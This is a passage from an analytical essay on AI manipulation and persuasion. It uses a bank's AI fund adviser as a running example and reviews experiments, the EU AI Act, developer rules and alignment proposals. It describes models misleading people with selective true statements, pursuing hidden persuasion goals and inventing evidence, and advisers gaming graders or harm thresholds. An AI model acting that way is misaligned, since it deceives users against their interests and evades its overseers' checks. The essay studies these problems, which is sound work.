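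The restricted model still increased belief in conspiracy theories (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.51 to 6.58 points). Costello and colleagues suggest that it did so by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or place two true claims side by side so that they imply a false one. The patient who saw only the three favourable studies was misled in this way. In the second study, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all conversations. Accuracy was not randomly assigned, so this comparison is only suggestive.

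The effect of an accuracy requirement probably depends on the subject. In a debate about tax policy, each side has plenty of true facts, so a persuader loses little without false ones. Someone defending a false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to use, which may be why the requirement mattered more in these experiments than in the political ones. Promoting a mediocre share fund is probably closer to the tax debate. The requirement also didn't restrict fear, flattery or other non-factual tactics, so the experiments tested only part of a facts-and-arguments rule.

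Models also vary in how they apply their own standards. In a fourth study, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear it argue for the theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude had a larger effect than Gemini, although 40.7 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 88.6 per cent of Gemini's. Telling a model to be accurate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Lin and colleagues found that models made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the political right, in all three countries studied. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that such uneven errors can occur even when a model is explicitly told to stay truthful.

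In the first two studies, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But a fact-checker has little to rebut when every statement is true and only the overall impression is wrong.

### Forbidding manipulative tactics

The other half of the rule, the ban on tactics that do not appeal to reason, has been tested more directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers describe rational persuasion as open about its goals and based on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. They describe harmful manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They also distinguish the harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone attempts manipulation, from harmful outcomes, which depend on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the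 resulting change is bad for the person.

Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive or invent information. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

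The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where the tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and 8.8 per cent when it was not. The instructions did not significantly affect how often people in those conversations changed their views, signed a petition or offered to donate money. But they led more people to strengthen their existing views in the finance conversations and more people to switch sides in the health conversations.

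People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but these are correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting.

The finding raises a problem for a rule that bans tactics. Over 90 per cent of the replies from the model without manipulative instructions contained none of the eight tactics the researchers looked for, and many of those replies would presumably pass a facts-and-arguments rule. But the model hid its goal and presented only one side, so it did not meet the study's definition of rational persuasion.

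Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, got a similar result in a smaller trial of 233 people. Participants considered a hypothetical problem, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and rated four options before and after talking to an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had designed one option to be best and the other three to be harmful. One version of the assistant was neutral and tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

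In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the plain manipulative assistant, 59.6 per cent with the one that had the list, and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one. (The figures in the paper's abstract are 62.3 per cent for the plain manipulative assistant and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one.) In problems about emotional difficulties, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent, in the same order.

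So the hidden goal caused the harm, and adding the list of strategies had no detectable further effect. The trial shows that withholding manipulative techniques from a model gives little protection if misleading people still serves the model's goal. It does not show that facts alone would have worked as well, because the plain manipulative assistant also knew each person's personality traits and had instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. It could have used many of the listed strategies without the list.

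Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, 28.9 per cent of those who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent for the assistant without it and none for the neutral one. Banning conspicuous tactics might therefore remove a warning sign without removing the motive.

The trial of shopping assistants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closest to the bank's situation. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot promoted the products and had instructions to conceal this, 40.7 per cent chose one. What the assistant said about the products apparently mattered more than the order in which it listed them.

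### What an informative experiment would look like

These trials cannot settle which processes count as rational. A person who changes her mind about a policy after hearing facts may have been manipulated or may have learned something. Sabour and colleagues could identify harmful choices because they had designed the options, but most political questions have no right answer set in advance by an experimenter. The conversations were also short, and the participants were volunteers in a study. An adviser that talks to the same customer for years could build trust that a 14-minute conversation cannot.

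Trust is especially hard to separate from reasoning. Someone who believes a chatbot's true statement may have checked it against what she knows, or she may believe whatever the chatbot tells her. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill in recognising it. The participants may have relied on the chatbot's judgement, though people can also learn facts through reasoning without getting better at judging new claims.

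A better experiment would vary the strength of the evidence separately from the way the AI presents it. Researchers would need questions with known answers and facts whose strength they could calculate. A fact has a strength of 4 if it is four times as probable when a claim is true as when it is false. Someone who starts at even odds and sees two independent facts of strength 4 should end up about 94 per cent sure of the claim (16/17). Four independent facts of strength 2 should have the same effect, and adding six irrelevant facts of strength 1 should change nothing.

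Each participant would be randomly assigned one set of facts. If people became surer after four weak facts than after two strong ones, or after the irrelevant facts were added, they would be responding to the number of claims independently of the evidence. In two other groups, the AI would choose facts at random for one and pick the most favourable facts for the other, and participants would know which method it used. The calculated answer would differ between those two groups, so the researchers could measure how far people allow for the way the facts were selected.

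The experiment should also vary the adviser's record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has a suitable design. A human or an AI adviser was either helpful or mixed in earlier rounds. In the final round, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and argued for a true claim half the time. If researchers also kept the final message the same in every group, any difference in how many people accepted it would be due to the adviser's record.

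Such an experiment is feasible but would have to be large. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two groups requires about 1,570 people per group. Eight groups would need about 12,500 people, far fewer than the 76,977 in the political experiments. A designer could learn from the results how closely each process tracks the evidence, which is more useful than a single label for "facts and arguments". But the results would apply more directly to questions with an undisputed answer, such as which fund charges less, than to the saver's choice between shares and cash.

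## Where law and AI developers draw the line

The European Union has banned some kinds of AI influence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models may influence people. Each of these rules is a stipulated partition, because legislators or developers decided what to permit without first measuring which responses track reasons.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also cause the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

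Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. But it doesn't require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, on the theory that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

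The Act doesn't define the techniques it forbids, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* do. These guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make her easier to influence. A technique can be manipulative even if she notices it, as long as she cannot resist it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

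Lawful persuasion, by contrast, may appeal to emotions as well as to reason. The Commission expects a persuasive system to explain its objectives, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information. This partition permits more than facts and arguments, and it would let the bank's adviser mention a real danger. But someone must still judge when an influence undermines autonomy, which is about as hard as judging when it bypasses reason.

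The law also differs from the channel rule by allowing influence through a given mental process in some cases and banning it in others. The European Commission does not consider it manipulative for a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques to speed up learning if the app is open about them and users freely consent. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking also falls outside the ban, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban would apply if an AI used the same techniques to push people into ruinous investments. A channel rule with a single label for subliminal influence would have to treat all three systems alike.

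The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules on enforcing the ban apply only from 2 August 2026. Most of the member states that took part in this first review saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, largely because they had little experience of applying them. Just over 10 per cent of the 547 respondents to a public consultation wanted further prohibitions. The Commission decided to keep monitoring AI companions and manipulative interface designs, and said that existing bans cover the most harmful cases.

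### Cohen's criticism

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was narrower, covering only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups vulnerable because of age or disability. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the proposal missed most of what makes manipulative AI dangerous.

Cohen's main objection relies on the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hidden content and hidden intent. A cinema that flashes an image for a millisecond hides the content of its message. A tobacco company that pays influencers to show cigarettes in their posts hides only its intent, since everyone can see the cigarettes. Cohen thinks hidden intent is what makes influence manipulative, so a ban on subliminal techniques would not cover the tobacco company's manipulation.

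She also doubts that anyone can say exactly where the subliminal begins. For example, an airline's website may preselect a seat that costs extra and mention the free option in small print, which passengers could read but many will overlook. Conscious perception also varies with age, tiredness and surroundings, so the same message might be subliminal for a person in the evening but not in the morning.

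Cohen also objects that the proposal treated certain groups as vulnerable and assumed that everyone else could look after themselves, whereas machine learning can find a particular person's weaknesses and the moments when they are greatest. In a sales document that leaked in 2017, Facebook's Australian branch claimed it could tell when young users felt stressed or anxious. The company denied targeting them on this basis.

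The final law largely met the objection about hidden content. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the law's coverage of manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament. The proposal mentioned only physical and psychological harm, but the final law also covers financial harm. It also applies to systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to.

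Legislators have only partly addressed the objection about vulnerability. They added people's social or economic situation to the list, but Cohen had already written that this change would not affect her analysis. The addition covers another kind of group, but still not the weaknesses of an individual. Loneliness, for instance, is not on the list, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission's guidelines are helpful, although they are not part of the law itself. Under them, exploiting loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a), and authorities may consider the effect on a specific individual when manipulation is personalised.

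Cohen and the legislators also disagree about harm. She considers covert manipulation undesirable even when it benefits people, because it prevents them from consciously pursuing their own aims, though she accepts that rare exceptions may be justified. She would therefore require a special justification for the chatbot that secretly helps smokers quit, but the AI Act requires none.

### The average consumer

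To tell whether a technique distorts behaviour, an authority needs some idea of how people normally respond. The European Commission suggests using a human model from EU consumer law, which protects an imaginary "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Judges use their own judgement to decide how this consumer would typically react to a sales practice, and they do not have to establish what percentage of real customers it misled.

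The law's model of the average consumer also sets a standard for real customers. If a customer believes a claim that the average consumer would see through, the law generally makes her bear that risk. A scientific model that predicted her mistake would not determine who is responsible for it.

For a long time it was unclear whether this model could include cognitive biases. The EU's Court of Justice considered the question in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian bank that offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. Customers signed both contracts with no time to reflect in between. The Italian consumer authority asked the bank to introduce a seven-day cooling-off period. When the bank did not, the authority found its practice aggressive and therefore unfair. The bank argued that it had made clear to customers that they could have the loan without the insurance.

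On 14 November 2024, according to IPPT's case summary, *CJEU* (2025), the Court held that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that a risk of bias does not always materially distort her behaviour. Offering a loan and insurance together may well create a framing bias, but the practice is not aggressive or unfair in all circumstances. Once an authority has established that a particular trader acted unfairly, it may require a cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

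In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call the judgment a "cautious update" of the average consumer. Poznański's partly critical commentary, *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, finds that the judgment allows lawyers to include biases and other limitations when they model this consumer.

The judgment offers little help to a designer who must decide how to label framing. The Court accepted that framing affects ordinary people but declined to conclude that a trader who frames an offer always acts unfairly. This fits the evidence that framing sometimes conveys information and sometimes doesn't. The verdict also depends on what the trader did, as well as on the customer's mental process.

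The average-consumer standard also leaves a gap for personalised influence. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, quotes the Court's remark that a practice would escape prohibition if it could only mislead "a very credulous or naïve consumer". That rule is sensible for a poster, since some people will misunderstand almost any advertisement. But if 20 of the bank's 1,000 customers believe everything the adviser tells them, and the adviser sends its most misleading message only to those 20, an average taken over all 1,000 would conceal the problem.

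The law has two ways to deal with this. Under the guidelines, an authority considers the average individual within the targeted group, which here would be the 20 credulous customers. Consumer law also protects vulnerable consumers as a separate category, and credulity can place someone in it. Both protections depend on the authority finding out whom the adviser selected.

### What the developers wrote

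The companies' rules apply to ordinary conversations, whether or not significant harm is likely. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic counts accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest as "legitimate epistemic actions", along with evidence and argument. Anthropic bans the model from exploiting "psychological weaknesses or biases" and separately requires it to be honest, which includes not creating false impressions through true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic also tells the model to avoid flattery and not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest.

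OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The February 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. Another passage tells the assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time.

Anthropic thus classifies influence mainly by how it works, while OpenAI's ban on steering starts from whose purpose the steering serves. Neither company gives a complete list of the responses that count as weaknesses or biases. A model that follows these rules therefore has to use its own picture of people to determine whether, say, the saver's trust in experts is a weakness.

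### Three messages

Three messages the bank's adviser could send make the differences clearer. Suppose the share fund beat cash in each of the past three years but lost 30 per cent of its value the year before. The adviser could tell the saver about the three good years and leave out the loss.

The adviser could also frighten her. She is 45, and if her cash earns no interest while inflation is 3 per cent, it will buy only about half as much when she is 67 (1/1.03²² ≈ 0.52). The adviser tells her this and adds that she might then struggle to heat her home, a realistic danger in her case.

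The adviser could also say nothing about the fund for six months and call her questions perceptive, however ordinary they are. By the time it recommends the fund, she trusts the adviser.

No regulator has ruled on these messages, so the verdicts below are only plausible readings of each text.

| Message | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
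| Three good years, without the loss | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely | Forbidden | Forbidden if the agenda is the assistant's own, less clear if it is the bank's |
| Warning about inflation | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted |
| Six months of compliments | Prohibited only if they exploit a weakness and significant harm is likely | Forbidden | Forbidden |

An adviser who shows a saver only selected returns would pass a rule that merely permitted sharing evidence, because everything the adviser says is true. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes similar cases as deception without lying, such as a seller who tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will soon need plenty. Anthropic's rule prohibits the adviser's selection because its honesty requirement covers selective emphasis. The rule's ban on exploiting weaknesses might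 not be enough, since a saver can draw a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence without having any weakness.

Under the AI Act, the omission probably counts as a deceptive technique. The European Commission notes that accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented, and that an informed decision requires knowing the risks of each option. Whether the ban applies then depends on the harm. If the saver moves £500 into the fund, it almost certainly doesn't apply, but it might if she moves everything she owns and cannot afford to lose it. Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so the bank could be liable under it in either case.

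The important words in OpenAI's rule are "of its own". The bank wants to sell the fund, and the assistant may have no agenda beyond following the bank's instructions. Read alone, the ban on steering might not cover an assistant that selects facts for its employer. The Model Spec's general rules on honesty could lead to a stricter verdict.

Anthropic and the Commission both allow appeals to emotion, so the adviser may give the warning about inflation. But the "accurate and relevant" standard is clearer about what the adviser may say than about how vividly or how often it may say it. The adviser could repeat the warning every evening with a new description of a cold house, and each message would be accurate. The Commission's examples of manipulation include background sounds or images that increase anxiety, though it doesn't specify how much anxiety is too much. Sunstein asks readers to consider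 whether various cases are manipulative, including frightening health warnings on cigarette packets and a political advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context.

The law and the companies' rules differ most over the compliments. The compliments make no claim about the fund and do not ask the saver to decide anything, so at first there is no decision for them to distort. To apply the ban, an authority would have to link them to her purchase months later and to a significant loss. The Commission's closest example of a prohibited system is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may drive some of them to harm themselves. A companion app designed only to be appealing and engaging is not banned if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Anthropic and OpenAI discourage flattery itself, so a single empty compliment from one of their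 models would break their rules.

### Judging afterwards and optimising in advance

A regulator can apply vague words such as "appreciably" and "significant" because she judges after the event, when she can see who lost money, read the messages and hear the bank's explanation. Vague wording also helps her deal with tactics that nobody foresaw. The bank could not defend itself merely by showing that its adviser had used only processes on an approved list, since the legal test depends on the technique and its effects.

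The bank also might not escape the ban by saying that nobody had planned the manipulation. In the guidelines, the European Commission applies the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their data or because those techniques earn better ratings in training. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

The same words have a different effect when a designer turns them into a constraint on an AI. Suppose the bank programs its adviser to block any message that its human model expects to cost a customer £1,000 or more. An adviser trained to increase sales has a reason to look for messages that cost customers less than that. If it persuades 100,000 customers to pay an unnecessary £200 each, they lose £20 million and the constraint blocks nothing. The adviser will also tend to find messages whose cost the human model underestimates.

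A regulator might do better, but the guidelines give her conflicting advice about such cases. She may consider how many people a system harms and whether small effects accumulate, yet the Commission also writes that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. Unlike the adviser, which has only the figure the bank gave it, she could decide that £200 is significant for a poor customer, or that several such losses together are.

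The companies' written rules can become targets in the same way. A model trained with a grader that checks each reply against the rules learns to satisfy the grader, much like the assistant that learned to hide its errors from its evaluator. The grader may penalise "What a perceptive question!" but miss "Most people never think to ask about charges", which flatters the saver just as effectively.

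Judging manipulation afterwards works only if somebody notices it. Anyone affected can complain to an authority, but people rarely complain about influence they didn't recognise. Cohen points out that shoppers understand the purpose of prices such as $9.99 partly because everyone sees them and journalists write about them. A message that an AI writes for one customer gets no such public scrutiny. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced an enforcement action under it. The Forum says the ban became enforceable in August 2025.

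Large fines cannot fully make up for this. A bank with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. If the chance of being caught were 1 per cent, the expected fine would be at most €7 million. A manipulative adviser that earned the bank an extra €20 million would still be profitable, unless the bank also expected to damage its reputation or have to compensate its customers.

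## Alternatives to labelling processes, and what each must assume

An honest adviser and a dishonest one can influence a person through the same mental process, so regulators and developers end up judging particular messages. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed criteria that would not require a designer to label processes as rational or irrational. But each criterion needs some account of the person, and that account usually includes an assumption that cannot be inferred from the person's behaviour.

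### Criteria from philosophy

The philosopher Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". On this view, someone can manipulate people without bypassing or subverting their rationality. The criterion therefore covers the chatbot that picks three favourable studies out of ten, even if the patient reasons faultlessly about them.

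A designer could test for this kind of failure without inspecting the planner's internals. She could invent 100 customers whom the share fund plainly suits and 100 whom it plainly doesn't, such as people who need their savings for a house deposit in six months. If the adviser recommends the fund to 96 of the suitable customers and 94 of the unsuitable ones, its recommendations hardly depend on whether the fund suits them. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the review by Steven Byrnes, suggested something similar. The outcome of honest advice depends on the listener, but an AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies will adapt its arguments until each listener does, so we can predict the outcome without knowing who is listening.

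The commenter concedes that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer. The test also works only for customers whom the designer can sort beforehand. An adviser could learn to advise well in clear cases and sell in doubtful ones, and our saver's case is doubtful. The designer can't say what reasons she has without knowing how much she values security compared with a higher return.

In Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, someone manipulates a person by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo thinks manipulators use people's rational faculties instead of bypassing them. His account would also cover an adviser that flatters the saver into a fund that happens to suit her. A check on her finances would miss this manipulation.

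An adviser trained on sales is harder to classify. It doesn't aim to make the saver respond badly to her reasons, since a sale earns the same score whether she responds well or badly. On a strict reading of "intentionally", this indifference might mean that the adviser isn't manipulative, although Gorin's wording seems to include it. The designer would have to decide whether a predictable side effect counts as intended. The designer would also need a model of how the saver responds to her reasons when nobody interferes, and a standard for when that response is adequate.

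Both accounts depend on what "reasons" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential ones. Suppose the saver believes that her employer's pension will pay her £20,000 a year, but the employer has cut it to £8,000. She has little subjective reason to invest, but a strong objective one. Suppose also that the fund owns tobacco shares. An adviser that describes the fund's returns but omits the tobacco tracks her prudential reasons but perhaps not her moral ones. The designer must choose a notion of reason before she can tell whether the adviser's messages pass, and she cannot work out which to choose from records of the saver's purchases.

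In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make another person's states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. This handles fear much better than a label does. The adviser may tell the saver about inflation and her heating bills, because some fear is appropriate, but describing a cold house to her every evening would make her dwell on it too much.

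Nagging is a problem for this account, as it is for trickery accounts in general, according to the encyclopedia. Suppose the adviser asks the saver every morning whether she has moved her savings yet, and she finally moves them to stop the questions. She correctly believes that this will stop them, and her irritation is appropriate. None of her mental states is faulty, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. A designer could add a ban on pressure, but would then need to specify how many reminders count as pressure.

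Philosophers also disagree about whose standard decides that a mental state is faulty. Noggle and some others use the influencer's own. On that view, an adviser whose human model wrongly rated panic as an apt response to a sale would not be manipulating anyone by causing panic. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, under which the adviser's mistake would not exempt it, but the designer would have to know how frightened the saver ought to be. She can calculate the ideal for some beliefs, as with the patient who should be 50 per cent sure after reading all ten studies, but there is no such calculation for fear.

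### Comparing a person with other versions of herself

AI researchers have mostly looked for something a machine could compute. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose systems whose overriding aim is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Such a system could make its job easier by changing what those people want, so the proposal needs a way to exclude manipulation. In 2024 Max Harms had suggested a stopgap, which Byrnes reviews. It penalises the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms knew the penalty would also discourage good influence, even a talk about the history of philosophy. He has since discarded the formula that contained the penalty because another part of the formula had a serious error.

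Byrnes objected that true information also changes goals. Harms replied in the comments that he meant ultimate values, not plans. The AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it could not tell him harrowing stories about pigs to change how much he cares about them. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated his criticism.

The distinction would let the bank's adviser tell the saver about charges, since she already wants to keep her money. Her fear of poverty is harder to classify. The adviser may correct it if it is a prediction about her old age, but must leave it alone if it is part of what she values. To apply the baseline, the AI therefore has to separate her reward function from the rest of her, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot do this from behaviour alone.

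Doing nothing is also a poor standard when other people are exerting influence. Suppose a gambling site is about to give the saver a taste for risk. If the adviser protects her, her values will differ from what they would have been if the adviser had done nothing, so the penalty discourages it from helping. A designer could limit the comparison to the next few minutes, before the site has had much effect, but an adviser could then shift her values a little at a time.

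Another baseline is what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. This standard allows large changes of mind, and it classes as manipulation the true but lopsided reports that led the greedy investor to the worse fund. Byrnes thinks it is worth considering but worries that a person might go mad given literally unlimited time, that reflection might have no single result, and that many people might never reach true beliefs.

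The criterion also places no limit on the means of influence. If the saver would choose shares after ideal reflection, a countdown timer that panics her into buying them satisfies it. Somebody also has to specify the good conditions for reflection. They presumably exclude exhaustion and terror, and perhaps include grief, loyalty or religious feeling. Deciding what may influence her reflection means again dividing mental processes into rational and non-rational, but for an imaginary version of her.

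A commenter on Byrnes's review outlined a proposal that consults many versions of a person. The commenter attributed it, with low confidence, to the research group ARC Theory. The AI considers the future selves that would result from each action it could take, and takes an action only if all those selves, taken together, like it. The selves can ask an honest AI what happened in the other cases. Suppose an advertisement could persuade anyone to fill the world with paperclips. The self who saw it would be delighted, but most of the others would learn about the paperclips and hate the result, so the AI would not show the advertisement.

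The verdict depends on how the AI counts the selves. If it could have ten conversations with the saver, and one would make her devoted to the bank, the nine other future savers would outvote the devoted one. But if it can word the devoted conversation in 90 ways and counts each wording separately, the devoted savers outvote the others 90 to 9. The designer must decide how much weight each possible action gets. The proposal also allows people to ignore future selves with crazy beliefs, so someone has to decide which beliefs count as crazy. The commenter expected the proposal to produce terrible results with extremely capable AI if it relied only on future humans, but thought it might work if people could hand the judging to a trustworthy AI before AI became that capable.

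### Indifference and approval

An AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting has no reason to steer them, but Byrnes doubts that it could explain difficult things well. One commenter on his review suggested a compromise, in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found but doesn't care what they conclude. If they understand an argument but dismiss it because of a bias, the AI does nothing further.

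This would be a large improvement on an adviser trained on sales. But understanding something sometimes means reaching a particular conclusion. Anyone who fully understands that two funds hold identical shares, and that one charges nine times as much, will conclude that the cheaper one is the better buy. An AI that promotes this understanding also promotes the conclusion. The designer needs a human model that can separate understanding from conclusion when they differ, and a measure of understanding, which Armstrong found hard to provide.

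Another commenter would allow exceptions to indifference for particular tasks. An AI that helps a company write its rules could explain the considerations it was asked about, without planning for the effects on the company's decisions. If it thought the rules were heading in a bad direction, it would leave a note with its reasons, which a person could read and reject, rather than bias the whole discussion. However, the designer has to list the permitted exceptions, and with each one makes a small stipulation about which influence is acceptable.

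The AI could instead learn to recognise which interactions people approve of, and avoid the others. Nobody has to define manipulation, because people's ordinary judgement already reflects their dislike of it. Byrnes expects this approach to look like the obvious solution to anyone who works on language models, but he worries that the AI could gradually shift the judgement it relies on.

Suppose the bank's customers approve of any message that is at most 5 per cent pushier than what they are used to, and the adviser makes its messages 5 per cent pushier every month. After four years the messages are about ten times as pushy (1.05⁴⁸ ≈ 10.4), and customers have approved of every one. The bank could hold the adviser to customers' original standards, but it would then ignore any good reason they had since found for changing them.

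One commenter proposed instructing the AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. Another replied that if the AI still wanted pink ponies, it would look for ways to get them through influence the user would not recognise as manipulation. The first commenter answered that an AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would not look for ways round it. This seems right, but it assumes that training has already made obedience stronger than all the AI's other goals.

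People could also give their judgement in advance. Another commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinion she will hold afterwards. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. Similarly, the saver might trust the view she would hold after comparing charges, but not after an evening of urgent messages. The commenter suggests training a fast AI to predict where a slow, trusted process of deliberation would lead.

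This has the advantage that the saver herself labels whole episodes, not abstract processes such as deference. But she has to foresee what an episode will be like. A reader commented on Byrnes's review that quite a few people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated. The commenter who proposed the idea of legitimacy expects a full account of it to be as complicated as human values.

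### Wants that change under influence

All these comparisons give some versions of a person authority over the others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically how to choose those versions in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one θ to another.

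In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now rates this at −100, but once converted he will rate it at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as they come in, its total from showing him the theories is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. It therefore converts him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. No behaviour is best by both his current standards and his standards after conversion, so the designer has to decide which the AI should follow.

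Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a flaw in each.

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI makes her easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI locks in her early views |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on them, and may still change her for the worse |
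| The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves the development of her wants unchanged | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | The AI may still use clickbait |
| Those of one chosen version of her | Someone must choose the version |
| Those of every version, each compared with inaction | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

A fixed standard doesn't prevent influence, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he lived it. An AI that serves his original ambition will urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. Using the wants he would have had without the AI as the standard gives the same result, because he would never have tried poetry and would still have the ambition.

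The most cautious objective in the comparison permits only what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguously desirable behaviour, which every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. The AI can still influence people in ways that meet this test. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making another worse off.

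Suppose the adviser could leave the saver cautious or make her bolder. If she is about to buy an index fund, telling her that an otherwise identical fund has lower charges is worth 50 to both versions of her. Urging her to buy shares is worth 40 to the bold version and −30 to the cautious one. The adviser may therefore tell her about the charges but may not urge her to buy shares, because that would leave the cautious version worse off.

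Now suppose the AI could also make the saver so loyal to the bank that she would want to pay the higher charge. That loyal version of her would veto the comparison of charges as well. The more ways an AI can change people, the more versions of them it has to satisfy, so a very persuasive AI might have to stay silent. The designer could disregard versions that only manipulation could produce, but that would require the definition of manipulation the designer was trying to avoid.

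Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how each action changes it. A real system would have to learn both, so their results describe the easy case. They also find that changing an example's story while keeping its numbers can make the same influence seem desirable, much as the sock did for the heroin model. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

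### Whether manipulation has a usable definition

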